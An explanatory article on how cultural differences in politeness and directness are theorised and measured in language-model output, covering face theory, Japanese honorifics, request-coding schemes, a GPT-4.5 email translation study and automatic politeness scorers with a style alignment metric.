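# Politeness, directness and turn-taking: how cultural differences in conversational style are measured in language models

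## How conversational style differs between cultures

People everywhere ask for favours, refuse invitations, apologise and disagree, but the wording they expect differs between cultures. In some places a good request is short and gives its reason, while in others the writer apologises first, uses a title instead of a first name, and leaves the reader a way to decline without saying no. The expected timing between turns in speech also varies. Linguistic style is the choice of wording, grammar and form of address that signals attitude and relationship, as distinct from content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and answer messages in dozens of languages, and researchers have begun to measure whether their style suits the people who read it. These measurements are based on a few ideas from linguistics, anthropology and social psychology,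 most of them decades old and nearly all disputed.

Take an employee who wants Friday off for a sister's wedding. An American might write to the supervisor:

> Hi Karen, I'd like to take Friday off for my sister's wedding. Does that work for you? Thanks, Dan

A Japanese employee writing to a department head called Tanaka might send something that comes out in English like this:

> Department Head Tanaka, thank you for your continued hard work. This is Sato from Sales. I am very sorry to trouble you when you are so busy. Owing to my sister's wedding, I wonder whether I might be permitted to take leave on Friday. I apologise for the inconvenience and humbly ask for your kind consideration.

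Both emails perform the same speech act (what an utterance does, here requesting), and both name the same day and reason. A chatbot that drafts the second email from the first has to keep the Friday and the wedding and change nearly everything else. A chatbot that answers such messages has a harder job, because it must also work out what people mean by them. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of a colleague who asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. An American who cannot manage it might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal the same doubt with a phrase that means "It is possible", which sounds something like a promise when translated literally.

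### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson gave the most influential account of why people use polite wording in *Politeness* (1987). They start from face, the public self-image that people want others to respect, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, distinguishes positive face, the desire to be approved of, from negative face, the desire to be left unimpeded. "Negative" is not a criticism here.

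A face-threatening act puts one of these at risk. Dan's request threatens Karen's negative face because she now has to find cover for Friday. If he told her that her rota was a mess, he would threaten her positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face* lists thanking as a threat to the speaker's negative face and apologising as a threat to the speaker's positive face. Tenzer and colleagues count requests, apologies, refusals, disagreements and thanks among the acts that make emails between subordinates and supervisors delicate.

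The mechanism depends on the assumption that people expect each other to talk efficiently unless there is some reason not to. Brown and Levinson borrowed this assumption from the philosopher Paul Grice. Dan could have written "Give me Friday off." When he uses more words than that, Karen looks for the reason and infers that he is being considerate, out of concern for her face.

Speakers have several ways to handle the threat, and Brown and Levinson ranked them by how much risk each one removes. The scheme, which the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) reproduces as a diagram, looks like this when Dan applies it to his request:

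| Strategy | What the speaker does | Dan's request |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | States the act plainly | "Give me Friday off." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking or common ground | "You love a wedding, Karen. How about letting me off on Friday for my sister's?" |
| Negative politeness | Apologises, hedges, leaves room to refuse | "I'm sorry to ask in a busy week, but could I possibly take Friday off?" |
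| Off record | Hints, so that nobody can hold the speaker to having asked | "My sister is getting married on Friday." |
| No act | Says nothing | |

A speaker can be polite without being indirect. The second version is friendly but still quite direct, so a researcher who scored only its directness would miss the friendliness.

To say which strategy a speaker will pick, Brown and Levinson proposed a formula for the weight of a face-threatening act *x*:

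*W*ₓ = *D*(S, H) + *P*(H, S) + *R*ₓ

*D* is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is the degree of imposition, as the culture ranks it. The heavier the act, the further down the table the speaker should go. Abbaschian (2026) points out in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that they offered the sum as an approximation. They also gave it no units.

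*Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation* (Hoebe, 2001) scores social distance and power from 0 to 3 each, and imposition from 1 to 3, on the view that every utterance imposes at least a little. The three scores add up to a total between 1 and 9. Hoebe places politeness strategies on the same range: 1 for a bald statement, 4 for positive politeness, 5 for a mixture of positive and negative politeness, 6 for negative politeness and 9 for a hint.

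Suppose Dan works beside Karen every day (*D* = 1), she has moderate power over him (*P* = 2), and a single day off is a small request in that office (*R* = 1). The weight is 4, which matches positive politeness, so a casual first-name email is about right. Sato has a more formal relationship with Tanaka (*D* = 2), Tanaka has a great deal of power over Sato (*P* = 3), and a day's absence that colleagues must cover is a medium imposition (*R* = 2). The weight is 7, a little above negative politeness. These values are invented, but they show where culture enters the formula. Members of two cultures can disagree about how big a favour a day off is and how far apart a supervisor and an employee stand. The weight also depends on circumstances. If Dan wanted two weeks off just before a product launch, *R* would rise to 3 and the total to 6, and he would probably apologise too.

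Adding the scores hides which ones are high. A stranger of equal rank (3 + 0 + 1) has the same total as Karen (1 + 2 + 1), though few people would write to both in the same way.

Hoebe tested the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, comparing the weight it gave for each speaker in each scene with the average value of the strategies the speaker used. The two correlated at 0.85, but this overstates the agreement because Hoebe first multiplied both figures by the speaker's number of utterances, so talkative characters scored high on both however polite they were. A direct comparison over the whole set found a significant difference between expected and observed politeness. The difference was not significant in scenes of ten or more utterances, but there were only about thirty such cases, and Hoebe notes that blunt lines and hints average out towards the middle in long scenes. Some of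 the mismatches were due to character. A Cockney taxi driver used many bald statements, and a servant girl kept her careful manner even after she had married the son of the house. On this evidence, the formula is more useful for identifying what to look at than for calculating how polite a speaker will be.

### When rank leaves no choice

Brown and Levinson built their model of politeness on three unrelated languages (English, south Indian Tamil, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico) and argued that its underlying principles were common to all people. The best-known challenge to this claim came from Japan.

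Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, used the sentence "Today is Saturday" to question the idea that polite forms exist to repair threats to face. A Japanese speaker can end this sentence with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on whom they are addressing, though the content stays the same and threatens no one's face. If these forms existed to repair threats, every Japanese sentence would have to be a threat. Matsumoto concluded that they acknowledge rank instead. In her account, Japanese people see themselves first as members of groups, and negative face, the want to protect one's own territory, "seems alien to Japanese".

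Matsumoto's other example is *yoroshiku onegai itashimasu*, the phrase that would close Sato's email in the original. People also use it when they are introduced to someone, often with *dōzo* in front. It means roughly "please treat me favourably", which is on its surface a request and so an imposition, yet Japanese speakers hear it as deferential. Matsumoto argued that the speaker here shows deference by imposing, contrary to Brown and Levinson's view that speakers show it by imposing less.

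The linguist Sachiko Ide called the general principle *wakimae*, which English-language writers translate as discernment. Ide's *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness* traces it to the many Japanese expressions that mark a speaker's attitude to the situation, and to a sense of self that divides the social world into in-group and out-group. Her 1989 article contrasted discernment, choosing forms that encode the ranks and roles of the people involved, with volition, deliberately using strategies such as joking or seeking agreement. Even "I'll go" requires discernment in Japanese, since the speaker must choose between the casual *iku*, the formal *ikimasu* and the humble *mairimasu*. Ide and four colleagues had argued in 1986 that both principles operate in every language, with discernment more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English. Scholars of other languages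 had similar complaints. Haugh (2005) cites many studies, most of which hold that negative face reflects an Anglo-American attachment to autonomy and explains politeness elsewhere badly.

In 1997 Usami, and separately Fukada and Asato, defended the formula by arguing that a superior has a high value of *P*, so everything one says to a superior weighs more, even a remark about the day of the week. On Hoebe's scales, telling Tanaka that it is Saturday comes to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, the same as Dan's request for two weeks off. This result is odd because, as Pizziconi (2003) points out in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, nobody has explained what there is to soften in "today is Saturday".

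Pizziconi's own reply is stronger and is based on the grammar. Speakers can use the humble construction in *onegai itashimasu* only for acts that do the other person no harm. A student can use it to offer to write out the class's email addresses for a teacher, but it sounds wrong in an offer to write an essay, although the teacher's rank is the same. *Dōzo* goes with invitations and begging but does not fit ordinary requests. The phrase is therefore a poor example of an imposition. It compliments the hearer by presenting them as someone who can grant favours, which makes it positive politeness as the original theory defines it.

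Japanese speakers also recognise that some matters are another person's territory. Pizziconi illustrates this with two sentences from the linguist Akio Kamio. One tells a friend flatly that he is overexcited, and the other asks, in effect, "aren't you a bit overexcited?" The second contains no honorifics, but it is gentler because the speaker pretends to be unsure about something that is the friend's business. Pizziconi concludes that politeness, even in Japanese, shows more in how speakers use polite forms than in the forms themselves. The chapter *Honorifics* goes further, treating variation in the use of honorifics as normal and their textbook meanings as what needs explaining.

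These replies make a good case that Japanese speakers care about both kinds of face. But speakers must still choose a verb ending that reflects their relationship to the listener, even in a sentence like "Today is Saturday", and this may matter more for a language model. A model writing in English can put off deciding how it stands to the user, whereas a model writing in Japanese has to decide before it can finish a sentence. It can therefore choose a form that does not fit the relationship, which extra apologies will not correct, or separately misjudge how much to apologise and hedge.

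Dimitrova-Galaczi criticises researchers for confusing politeness in the everyday sense, meaning correct and considerate behaviour, with politeness as a technical term for the handling of face. A native speaker who rates an email as polite is using the everyday sense, while a researcher who counts its hedges or codes its directness is using something closer to the technical one. The two can therefore disagree about the same email without either being wrong. Politeness research has also changed since the 1980s. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a shift towards treating politeness as something people negotiate during an interaction, and a score for a single message captures little of that negotiation.

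### Context, power distance and the scores of nations

Politeness theory starts with a single act between two people, whereas many studies of language models start with whole countries. These studies draw their descriptions of those countries from the work of Edward Hall and Geert Hofstede.

Hall, an American anthropologist, contrasted high-context and low-context communication in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, most of the meaning lies in the setting and in what the parties already know about each other, while in low-context communication it lies in the words. For example, a Japanese colleague can understand "It is possible" as a warning that a report might not be ready by five o'clock, because they know how a confident answer would have sounded. Hall placed cultures on this spectrum using observation and examples, without a survey or a measurement scale.

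In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), the Dutch social psychologist Hofstede used questionnaires that IBM employees had filled in around 1970 to score countries on several dimensions. One dimension, power distance, is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. Another, individualism, is the extent to which people look after themselves and their close family rather than belonging to larger groups that protect them in return for loyalty.

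Tenzer and colleagues combine the two schemes in the usual way. They describe American business culture as low-context, individualist and low in power distance, and Japanese business culture as high-context, collectivist and high in power distance. They connect these differences to American frankness and to Japanese indirectness, honorifics and frequent apologies. This description roughly fits Dan and Sato, but the labels are coarser than the numbers behind them. In Hofstede's original figures, Japan scores 54 for power distance, against 40 for the United States and 104 for Malaysia, which puts Japan near the middle of the range. A national preference for hierarchy therefore explains at most part of the deference in Sato's email.

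Critics usually object that both schemes treat nations as uniform. In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that Hofstede had inferred the culture of entire countries from the staff of a single company. Hofstede himself warned against using country scores to describe individuals. An average for Japan does not show how people write to each other at a Tokyo start-up or in a rural town hall, or what Tanaka would like to receive.

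A model's score on a survey of cultural values, even if accurate, does not show how the model writes. Tenzer and colleagues describe a common kind of study, in which researchers put Hofstede's survey questions to a model, compute its scores and compare them with countries' scores. OpenAI's GPT models scored close to the United States and further from non-Western countries. But a model might endorse deference to superiors in the survey and then write a blunt message to a department head. Tenzer and colleagues cite Kharchenko and coauthors, who found that models recognised differences in values between countries but seldom adjusted their answers to them.

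### Pragmatic failure

Suppose the chatbot translates Dan's email into grammatically perfect Japanese, including the first name, and sends it to Tanaka. Tanaka might well be offended. In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas called this kind of misunderstanding pragmatic failure. The hearer understands the sentence but reads into it a force or attitude the speaker did not intend.

Thomas distinguished two sorts of pragmatic failure. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker carries over a wording that has a different force in the other language. One of her examples is the Russian *konechno*, "of course", which Russians use as a warm yes. If a visitor asks whether a restaurant is good and a Russian answers in English "Of course", the visitor may hear "What a stupid question." In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges the situation itself, such as how large the favour is or who may ask it of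 whom. In the formula's terms, the first speaker judges the weight correctly but chooses the wrong words, while the second uses the wrong values for distance, power or imposition. A phrase list might correct the first kind of failure, but correcting the second requires knowing how people in that setting see their obligations.

Thomas also noticed that listeners make allowances for bad grammar because it marks the speaker as a learner, whereas a fluent speaker who strikes the wrong tone seems rude. Language models write fluent prose in the major languages, so readers have little reason to make allowances for them, or for a person who sends an email that a model wrote. A model's mistake in tone may also go uncorrected. Abbaschian cites a finding by Corti and Gillespie that people are less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

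### Nationality and language as stand-ins

To test a model for these differences, researchers need to know a user's culture, which they can't observe directly. They usually use nationality or language as a proxy, for practical reasons. Researchers can ask for a participant's country in one survey question, Hofstede's scores are reported by country, and a text's language can be identified from the text itself.

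One language can serve many cultures, as English does in Texas, Lagos and Delhi, and one country can hold many languages, as India does. Age, class, region and trade also shape how people talk, even when they share a language and a country, as Hoebe's taxi driver and servant girl do. The debate over Japanese politeness doesn't capture all of this variation because, as Pizziconi notes, her own analysis and arguably all the work she discusses deal with the standard variety based on Tokyo.

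Tenzer and colleagues report that a model's output tends to follow the culture associated with the prompt's language, so the same question can bring out different values in English and Japanese. If a model's reply becomes more deferential when a researcher switches the prompt from English to Japanese, the model may have adapted to a Japanese reader, or it may equally have produced the kind of text that Japanese prompts usually lead to, regardless of the reader. To tell which happened, researchers need cases where language and nationality don't match, which are common enough in real offices. For example, Sato may have to write in English to Karen, who runs the Tokyo branch of an American firm and has lived in Japan for twenty years. The right reply would be Dan's email if the test went by language and the long apology if it went by Sato's nationality, but Karen may want something in between.

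## Measuring politeness and directness in text written by models

A model can correctly answer that a Japanese department head expects an apology and still leave it out of the email it drafts. One common kind of test, described in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), would miss this because the model only has to choose the correct interpretation of an utterance. To find out how a model writes, researchers have to measure its text. Linguists usually do this by hand, labelling each phrase by its function. Computer scientists more often train a second model to score texts for politeness or formality. Hand labelling shows which phrases changed, but only in a few texts. An automatic scorer can handle thousands, but it gives little idea why one text scored higher than another.

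### Coding a request by hand

Most hand coding goes back to the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which compared how speakers of different languages make requests and apologies. Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published its results in 1989. To get comparable material, the project's members used discourse completion tasks, short written dialogues with one line left blank. In one of them, a student wants his flatmate to clean the kitchen after a party. The participant writes the student's line above a printed reply in which the flatmate agrees. Since every participant responds to the same situation, differences in wording should come from the language or the culture, including how large a favour people in that culture consider cleaning up to be.

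Blum-Kulka developed the discourse completion task in 1982. Wojtaszek (2016), in *Thirty Years of Discourse Completion Test in Contrastive Pragmatics Research*, says that "hundreds and thousands" of papers have used it since, and that it has strong opponents as well as supporters. The usual objection is that people write what they imagine they would say, which may be tidier than real talk. This matters less when the task is to write an email, because people write emails anyway.

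Coders look for the head act, the part of a message that would make the request by itself, and place it on a scale of directness. The project's scale had nine levels, which look like this for Dan's day off:

| Level | Name | Dan's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imperative | "Give me Friday off." |
| 2 | Explicit performative | "I'm asking you for Friday off." |
| 3 | Hedged performative | "I have to ask you for Friday off." |
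| 4 | Obligation statement | "You'll have to give me Friday off." |
| 5 | Want statement | "I'd like to take Friday off." |
| 6 | Suggestion | "How about giving me Friday off?" |
| 7 | Preparatory question | "Could I take Friday off?" |
| 8 | Strong hint | "My sister is getting married on Friday." |
| 9 | Mild hint | "It's a busy week for my family." |

Researchers often group the nine request strategies into direct requests (1 to 5), conventionally indirect ones (6 and 7) and hints (8 and 9). In Blum-Kulka's 1987 study, speakers of Hebrew and English judged the conventionally indirect forms the most polite, ahead of hints, so the numbering does not rank requests by politeness. Hints also impose on the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants.

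House and Kádár returned to the project's principles in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (2021). They complain that well-known later studies replaced linguistic categories with psychological and sociological ones, and they prefer to avoid terms such as "values" and "identity". This approach suits the study of language models because a coder can count the apologies in a model's email without deciding whether the model values humility. Their scheme has core categories, such as forms of address, that fit almost any speech act in any language. Each core category contains finer codes that may belong to one culture, such as the Japanese suffixes *-san* and *-sama*. House and Kádár also want the insider's view of a language to balance the outsider's, so a researcher who is not Japanese should code Japanese with the help of someone who is.

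A coder using this scheme might mark up Dan's email as follows:

| Line | Category | What the coder notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi Karen," | Alerter (form of address) | First name, no title |
| "I'd like to take Friday off" | Head act | Want statement, from the speaker's point of view |
| "for my sister's wedding." | Supportive move | A reason, which coders call a grounder |
| "Does that work for you?" | Supportive move, or a second head act | Asks whether Karen can agree, from her point of view |
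| "Thanks," | Supportive move | Thanks Karen before she has agreed |
| "Dan" | Alerter | First name |

The fourth line is difficult to code because a coder who treats the question as the request will put the email at level 7, while one who treats the first sentence as the request will put it at level 5. Sato's email begins with a title and a surname, apologises before asking, intensifies the apology with "very" and softens the request with "I wonder whether I might be permitted". But it closes with "humbly ask for your kind consideration", which is in form an explicit performative, so one of the most deferential lines in the email sits near the direct end of the scale.

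### Five American emails in Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues used House and Kádár's scheme to test whether GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, adapts its style when it translates. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. In one email the subordinate asks for two more days to finish a report, and in the others he or she declines an after-hours event, objects to an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending incorrect data, and thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal.

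The model translated each email under three prompts. The plain prompt was only an instruction to translate the email into Japanese. The audience-targeted prompt gave the model the role of a bilingual business translator, identified the writer as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and requested a polite tone. The instructional prompt added Japanese business etiquette rules for job titles, opening and closing formulas, honorifics, indirectness and apologies.

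Two coders, one of them a native speaker of Japanese, first coded the English emails separately and settled their differences. The Japanese coder then coded all fifteen translations. These are some of the counts, with the softeners added up across all their types:

| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
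| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrases from the writer's point of view ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Apologies placed before the main act | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Softeners of all types | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Self-deprecating remarks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added *-san* or *-sama*, as in "Karen-san". Under the audience-targeted prompt it switched to surnames, and under the instructional prompt it added job titles. The five first names in the last column come from signatures that give the writer's full name. Intensifiers roughly doubled once the model was told the reader was Japanese. In these emails they mostly strengthen apologies and thanks, so they add deference.

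Tenzer and colleagues describe a stepwise shift from one prompt to the next in four of their six categories. The counts for forms of address fit that description well. For intensifiers, nearly all the change came with the audience-targeted prompt, and the etiquette rules added nothing further. Apologies before the main act already appeared twice under the plain prompt, and the longer prompts hardly changed their number. The loss of "I" is weak evidence of cultural adaptation, because any natural translation into Japanese would drop such pronouns. The instructional prompt also listed several of the features that the coder later counted, including job titles, so the model's use of titles under that prompt doesn't show whether it would choose them without being told to.

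Directness hardly changed, although the instructional prompt mentioned that Japanese communication is often indirect. The coders found only four to six phrases to rank in each set of five emails, and these phrases fell on five of the scale's levels. With those levels numbered from 1 (most direct) to 5 (least direct), the average was 2.7 for the English originals, 3.2 for the plain prompt, 3.0 for the audience-targeted prompt and 2.2 for the instructional prompt. The translations made with the most careful instructions were slightly more direct than the originals, but there were far too few phrases to conclude much from this.

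GPT-4.5 may have failed to make the requests less direct, or the scale may not capture how Japanese requests are softened. A formula like the last line of Sato's email states the request openly and shows deference through humble verbs, which the coder records separately. For example, all three sets of translations used the honorific passive in phrases that mean something like "could I humbly receive your consideration?" A study that reported only levels of directness would have missed most of the adaptation.

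The scale was also designed for requests, but four of the five emails are not requests. *Speech acts and interaction in second language pragmatics*, a position paper in the tradition of House's earlier work, argues against treating "refusing" and "agreeing" as speech acts. It treats them as moves in an exchange, which a person can make with many different speech acts. The employee who declines the after-hours event might apologise, give a reason or state a preference, and it is unclear which of these a coder should rank for directness.

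One of the additions may also change the meaning of the message. In the request for more time, the American writer explains that a dashboard is out of date and that the colleague who owns it will update it within a day. Under the instructional prompt, GPT-4.5 inserted a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The coder counted this as self-deprecation, a Japanese way to ease a request. But the writer had admitted no such failure, and a supervisor could take the phrase literally. A measure of cultural fit alone would reward the model for admitting a mistake on the writer's behalf. One way to avoid this is to score the preservation of meaning separately from expression style and cultural specificity, as *A Benchmark for Translations Across Styles and Language Variants* (2025) does.

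### What Japanese readers thought of the emails

Counts of honorifics do not show whether anyone likes the result, so Tenzer and colleagues also recruited fifty native speakers of Japanese online. Each read all fifteen translations in random order, without the English. They rated how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were, and how willing they would be to go along with the email, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages were:

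| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience-targeted | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Instructional | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one on appropriateness (*p* = 0.008 for the audience-targeted prompt and 0.002 for the instructional one), and they did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.33). For willingness to comply, the only significant difference was between the plain and instructional prompts (*p* = 0.011). A second analysis that allowed for differences between readers and between emails gave the same pattern. Most of the benefit to a user therefore comes from saying who will read the email.

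The best prompt raised scores by only about a third of a point, and even the plain translations, which used first names, scored well above the midpoint of 4. It is hard to tell how much room for improvement remained, because the readers saw no emails written by Japanese employees. If those had scored 5.9, the instructional prompt would have nearly matched them, but if they had scored 6.8, a large gap would have remained.

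The wording of the questions may have hidden some faults. In the sample item, readers say whether, as a supervisor, they would be satisfied because the email is polite enough. A grovelling email would meet that standard, so the item detects rudeness better than excessive politeness. The researchers also averaged the ratings for politeness, directness and formality into one score, so the result doesn't show how readers judged directness, the one thing that hardly changed in the coding.

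Newer models also change their style with the language of the prompt. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more high-context drafts when prompted in Japanese. Language also affects the advice that models give. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) asked eight models 600 questions about dealing with other people, in twelve languages, and made them choose between confronting the other person, redirecting the matter and disengaging. Compared with answering in English, answering in the local language moved the models away from confrontation and towards redirection, and did so more than the other methods tested. A coder who looked only at wording would miss this difference, because it is in what the models recommend.

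### Scorers trained on native speakers' ratings

Tenzer and colleagues took about fifty hours to code twenty short emails. The obvious alternative is automatic scoring, and the simplest method uses a word list. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) describes English lists with categories such as gratitude ("appreciate", "thank you") and apologising ("sorry", "apologies"), which other researchers have extended to Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. A program can count these words in any number of texts, but it will also count sarcastic uses, such as "Thank you for wasting my morning", as gratitude.

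A trained scorer learns from people's ratings of whole messages. *Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023) provides such ratings for politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Its dataset contains 22,800 snippets of conversation from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Native speakers of each language rated the snippets in that language from −2 (very rude) to 2 (very polite).

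Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, used these ratings to train copies of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. They trained a separate copy for each language to score a text's politeness from 0 to 1. They did the same for formality and for intimacy, meaning how close the writer and reader seem to be, which made fourteen scorers in total. A sharp English complaint that a topic had been "debated to death" scored 0.024 for politeness, while a milder version, "Oh I believe this was already debated!", scored 0.465.

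Each language has its own copy of the scorer because the same feature, such as a first name, can affect politeness differently in each language, and a single scorer trained on all the languages could blur the difference. The English score estimates how polite the message seems to English speakers, and the Japanese score estimates how polite the translation seems to Japanese speakers.

The scores have the same limits as the ratings used to train the scorer. Wikipedia editors are mostly strangers who argue as equals, so a scorer trained on their discussions has had few examples of a subordinate writing to a department head. Raters may also respond to what a message asks for, not only its wording. For *TyDiP* (2022), an earlier nine-language politeness dataset that also used Wikipedia discussions, raters were instructed to give one score based on both the phrasing and the nature of the request.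 A model trained on such scores could rate a request for a large favour as ruder than an identically worded request for a small one.

Language models judge some politeness cues more reliably than others. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts checked a model's explanations of what made messages polite. They mostly agreed with it about "please" and "thank you", but thought it gave too much credit to hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". It also treated "we" as a sign of solidarity in a message where the word referred to an institution. Models are least reliable where politeness depends more on ritual than on wording, as in taarof, the Persian system in which people refuse and repeat offers before accepting them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can sound polite in these exchanges and still act inappropriately.

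Checking grammar can help measure politeness in languages that mark it in word endings. *LoCar* (2026) tests in-car assistants on the levels of formality in Korean. When a language model alone judged which level a reply used, its agreement with human judges averaged 0.69. It often confused two neighbouring levels, the polite *haeyo* and the more deferential *hapsyo*. Agreement rose to 0.94 once the researchers added a simple rule that checks verb endings. A similar rule could check whether a Japanese email ends its sentences politely, but not whether the writer apologised enough.

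### The style alignment score

Havaldar and colleagues built their scorers to test translation. Suppose *C*₁ is the scorer for the original language, *C*₂ the scorer for the target language and *T* the translator. Ideally, every text *x* would seem as polite to its new readers as it did to the old ones:

*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*T*(*x*))

No translator achieves this for every text, so the researchers measure how closely the two sets of numbers go together. For a collection of texts *X* translated from language L₁ into language L₂, the style alignment score is

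*A*(L₁, L₂) = *r*(*C*₁(*X*), *C*₂(*T*(*X*)))

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. A score of 1 means that the scores of the translations rise and fall in a straight line with those of the originals, and a score of 0 means that the two have no such relationship.

The style alignment score sets a different goal from Tenzer and colleagues' prompts. If an employee writes a furious email, an equally furious translation would score high on style alignment. Under the instructional prompt, the translation should be courteous because the writer is a subordinate. Which translation is better depends on whether the writer meant to be rude.

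Havaldar and colleagues tested six systems with a simple request to translate. Google Translate had the best average across languages and styles, at 0.58. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.2-11B performed about equally well, while the smaller Gemma-7B and NLLB-1.3B did clearly worse. These language models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scorers also make errors, and even a perfect translator would not reach 1.

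Scores were lowest for translation into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, which the researchers group as non-Western languages. With GPT-4, politeness alignment was 0.39 for Japanese and 0.61 for English. However, GPT-4 scored higher on formality for Portuguese (0.50) than for English (0.46). Its low intimacy score for Portuguese (0.29) may be partly due to the scorer, whose typical error was nearly twice as large in Portuguese as in English. The Japanese politeness scorer was about as accurate as the English one, so a weak scorer does not explain the politeness gap between those two languages.

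Standard measures of translation quality did not detect these problems. Havaldar and colleagues also ran GEMBA and CometKiwi, two popular automatic measures that judge a translation without comparing it to a human version. For every system, the two measures agreed well with each other, but neither had a significant positive correlation with style alignment. A developer who relied on them could release a factually accurate translator without noticing that its tone is wrong.

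The style alignment score has a blind spot too, because a correlation ignores both the size of differences and the overall level. Take three messages, one rude, one neutral and one polite, and two translators:

| Message | Original | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Polite | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose Translator A moves all politeness scores towards the middle of the scale, so that an insult sounds like mild impatience and warm praise like a formality, while Translator B makes every message ruder by 0.2. Both translators' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the originals and would get a perfect style alignment score. The average gap between original and translation would show both errors (0.13 for A and 0.2 for B), and comparing the spread of the scores would show A's.

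### The drift towards neutral style

Havaldar and colleagues did compare the spread of politeness in messages that native speakers wrote in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with the spread in English messages translated into those languages. They found that real systems behave rather like Translator A. The standard deviation of the politeness scores, which measures their spread, dropped from 0.23 in the native text to 0.17 in the translations for Spanish, from 0.20 to 0.09 for Japanese and from 0.20 to 0.13 for Chinese. Very rude and very polite messages exist in the native text but are rare in the translations.

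In one of their examples, a Japanese Wikipedia editor objects to a demand to withdraw a request for comments. The original message has a politeness score of 0.25. GPT-4's plain translation, which includes the line "I'm in trouble if I'm asked to remove it", scores 0.566. It loses the editor's irritation and makes them sound worried instead. An English-speaking editor who read it might not notice the quarrel.

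The size of the drift is less certain because the scorers are not very precise. Their typical error for politeness averaged 0.157, about six-tenths of a step on the original five-step scale. For Japanese it was 0.160, compared with a spread of 0.20 in native text. If that spread describes the raters' scores, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 0.20, and the trained scorer's error is only a fifth lower.

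Training penalises large errors heavily, so a scorer like this tends to give uncertain cases a score near the average, which narrows the spread of its scores whatever the texts are like. Havaldar and colleagues do not specify whether the native spread comes from the human raters or from the scorers. The comparison is fair if the scorers produced both figures, but if the native figure comes from raters, part of the drift is an artefact. With an error of 0.160, a well-calibrated scorer would give native Japanese text a spread of only about 0.12, so the real fall would be from 0.12 to 0.09. By the same calculation, native Spanish would have a spread of about 0.16 and native Chinese about 0.14, so the translations' 0.17 and 0.13 would show almost no drift.

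Another possible explanation is that Japanese editors wrote the native messages, while English-speaking editors wrote the ones that the systems translated. If English-speaking editors are less often extremely rude or polite by Japanese standards, even faithful translations would have a narrower spread of politeness scores. Scoring native Japanese messages beside English messages translated by bilingual people would help to separate these explanations.

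Even so, some of the drift is probably real. When the researchers used a better method to translate with GPT-4, the spread measured by the same scorers rose from 0.14 to 0.18 in Spanish, from 0.10 to 0.13 in Japanese and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Chinese. The plain translations were therefore more neutral than they had to be, even by these scorers' conservative scores. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found a related problem when it compared the emotion words in human and machine translations. The machine versions did not reliably preserve the emotional vocabulary.

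### Translating with native examples

The better method gives the model examples of how native speakers express the same level of politeness. Havaldar and colleagues call it RASTA, for Retrieval-Augmented Stylistic Alignment. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Say the task is to translate a rude English message into Japanese:

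1. The researchers average the embeddings of rude messages by Japanese speakers, and separately those of rude English messages translated into Japanese.
2. They subtract the second average from the first. The result represents how native rudeness in Japanese differs from translated rudeness.
3. They add this difference to the embedding of the new English message.
4. They look for the five Japanese messages whose embeddings are closest to the result.
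5. They put these five messages into the prompt as examples and ask the model to translate the English one.

With GPT-4, average politeness alignment rose from 0.53 under the plain prompt to 0.70. Japanese gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.70. Formality rose from 0.48 to 0.75 and intimacy from 0.45 to 0.55, while standard quality measures barely changed. The irritated Japanese editor's words now score 0.277 in English, close to the original 0.25, and the editor calls the demand "rather inconvenient".

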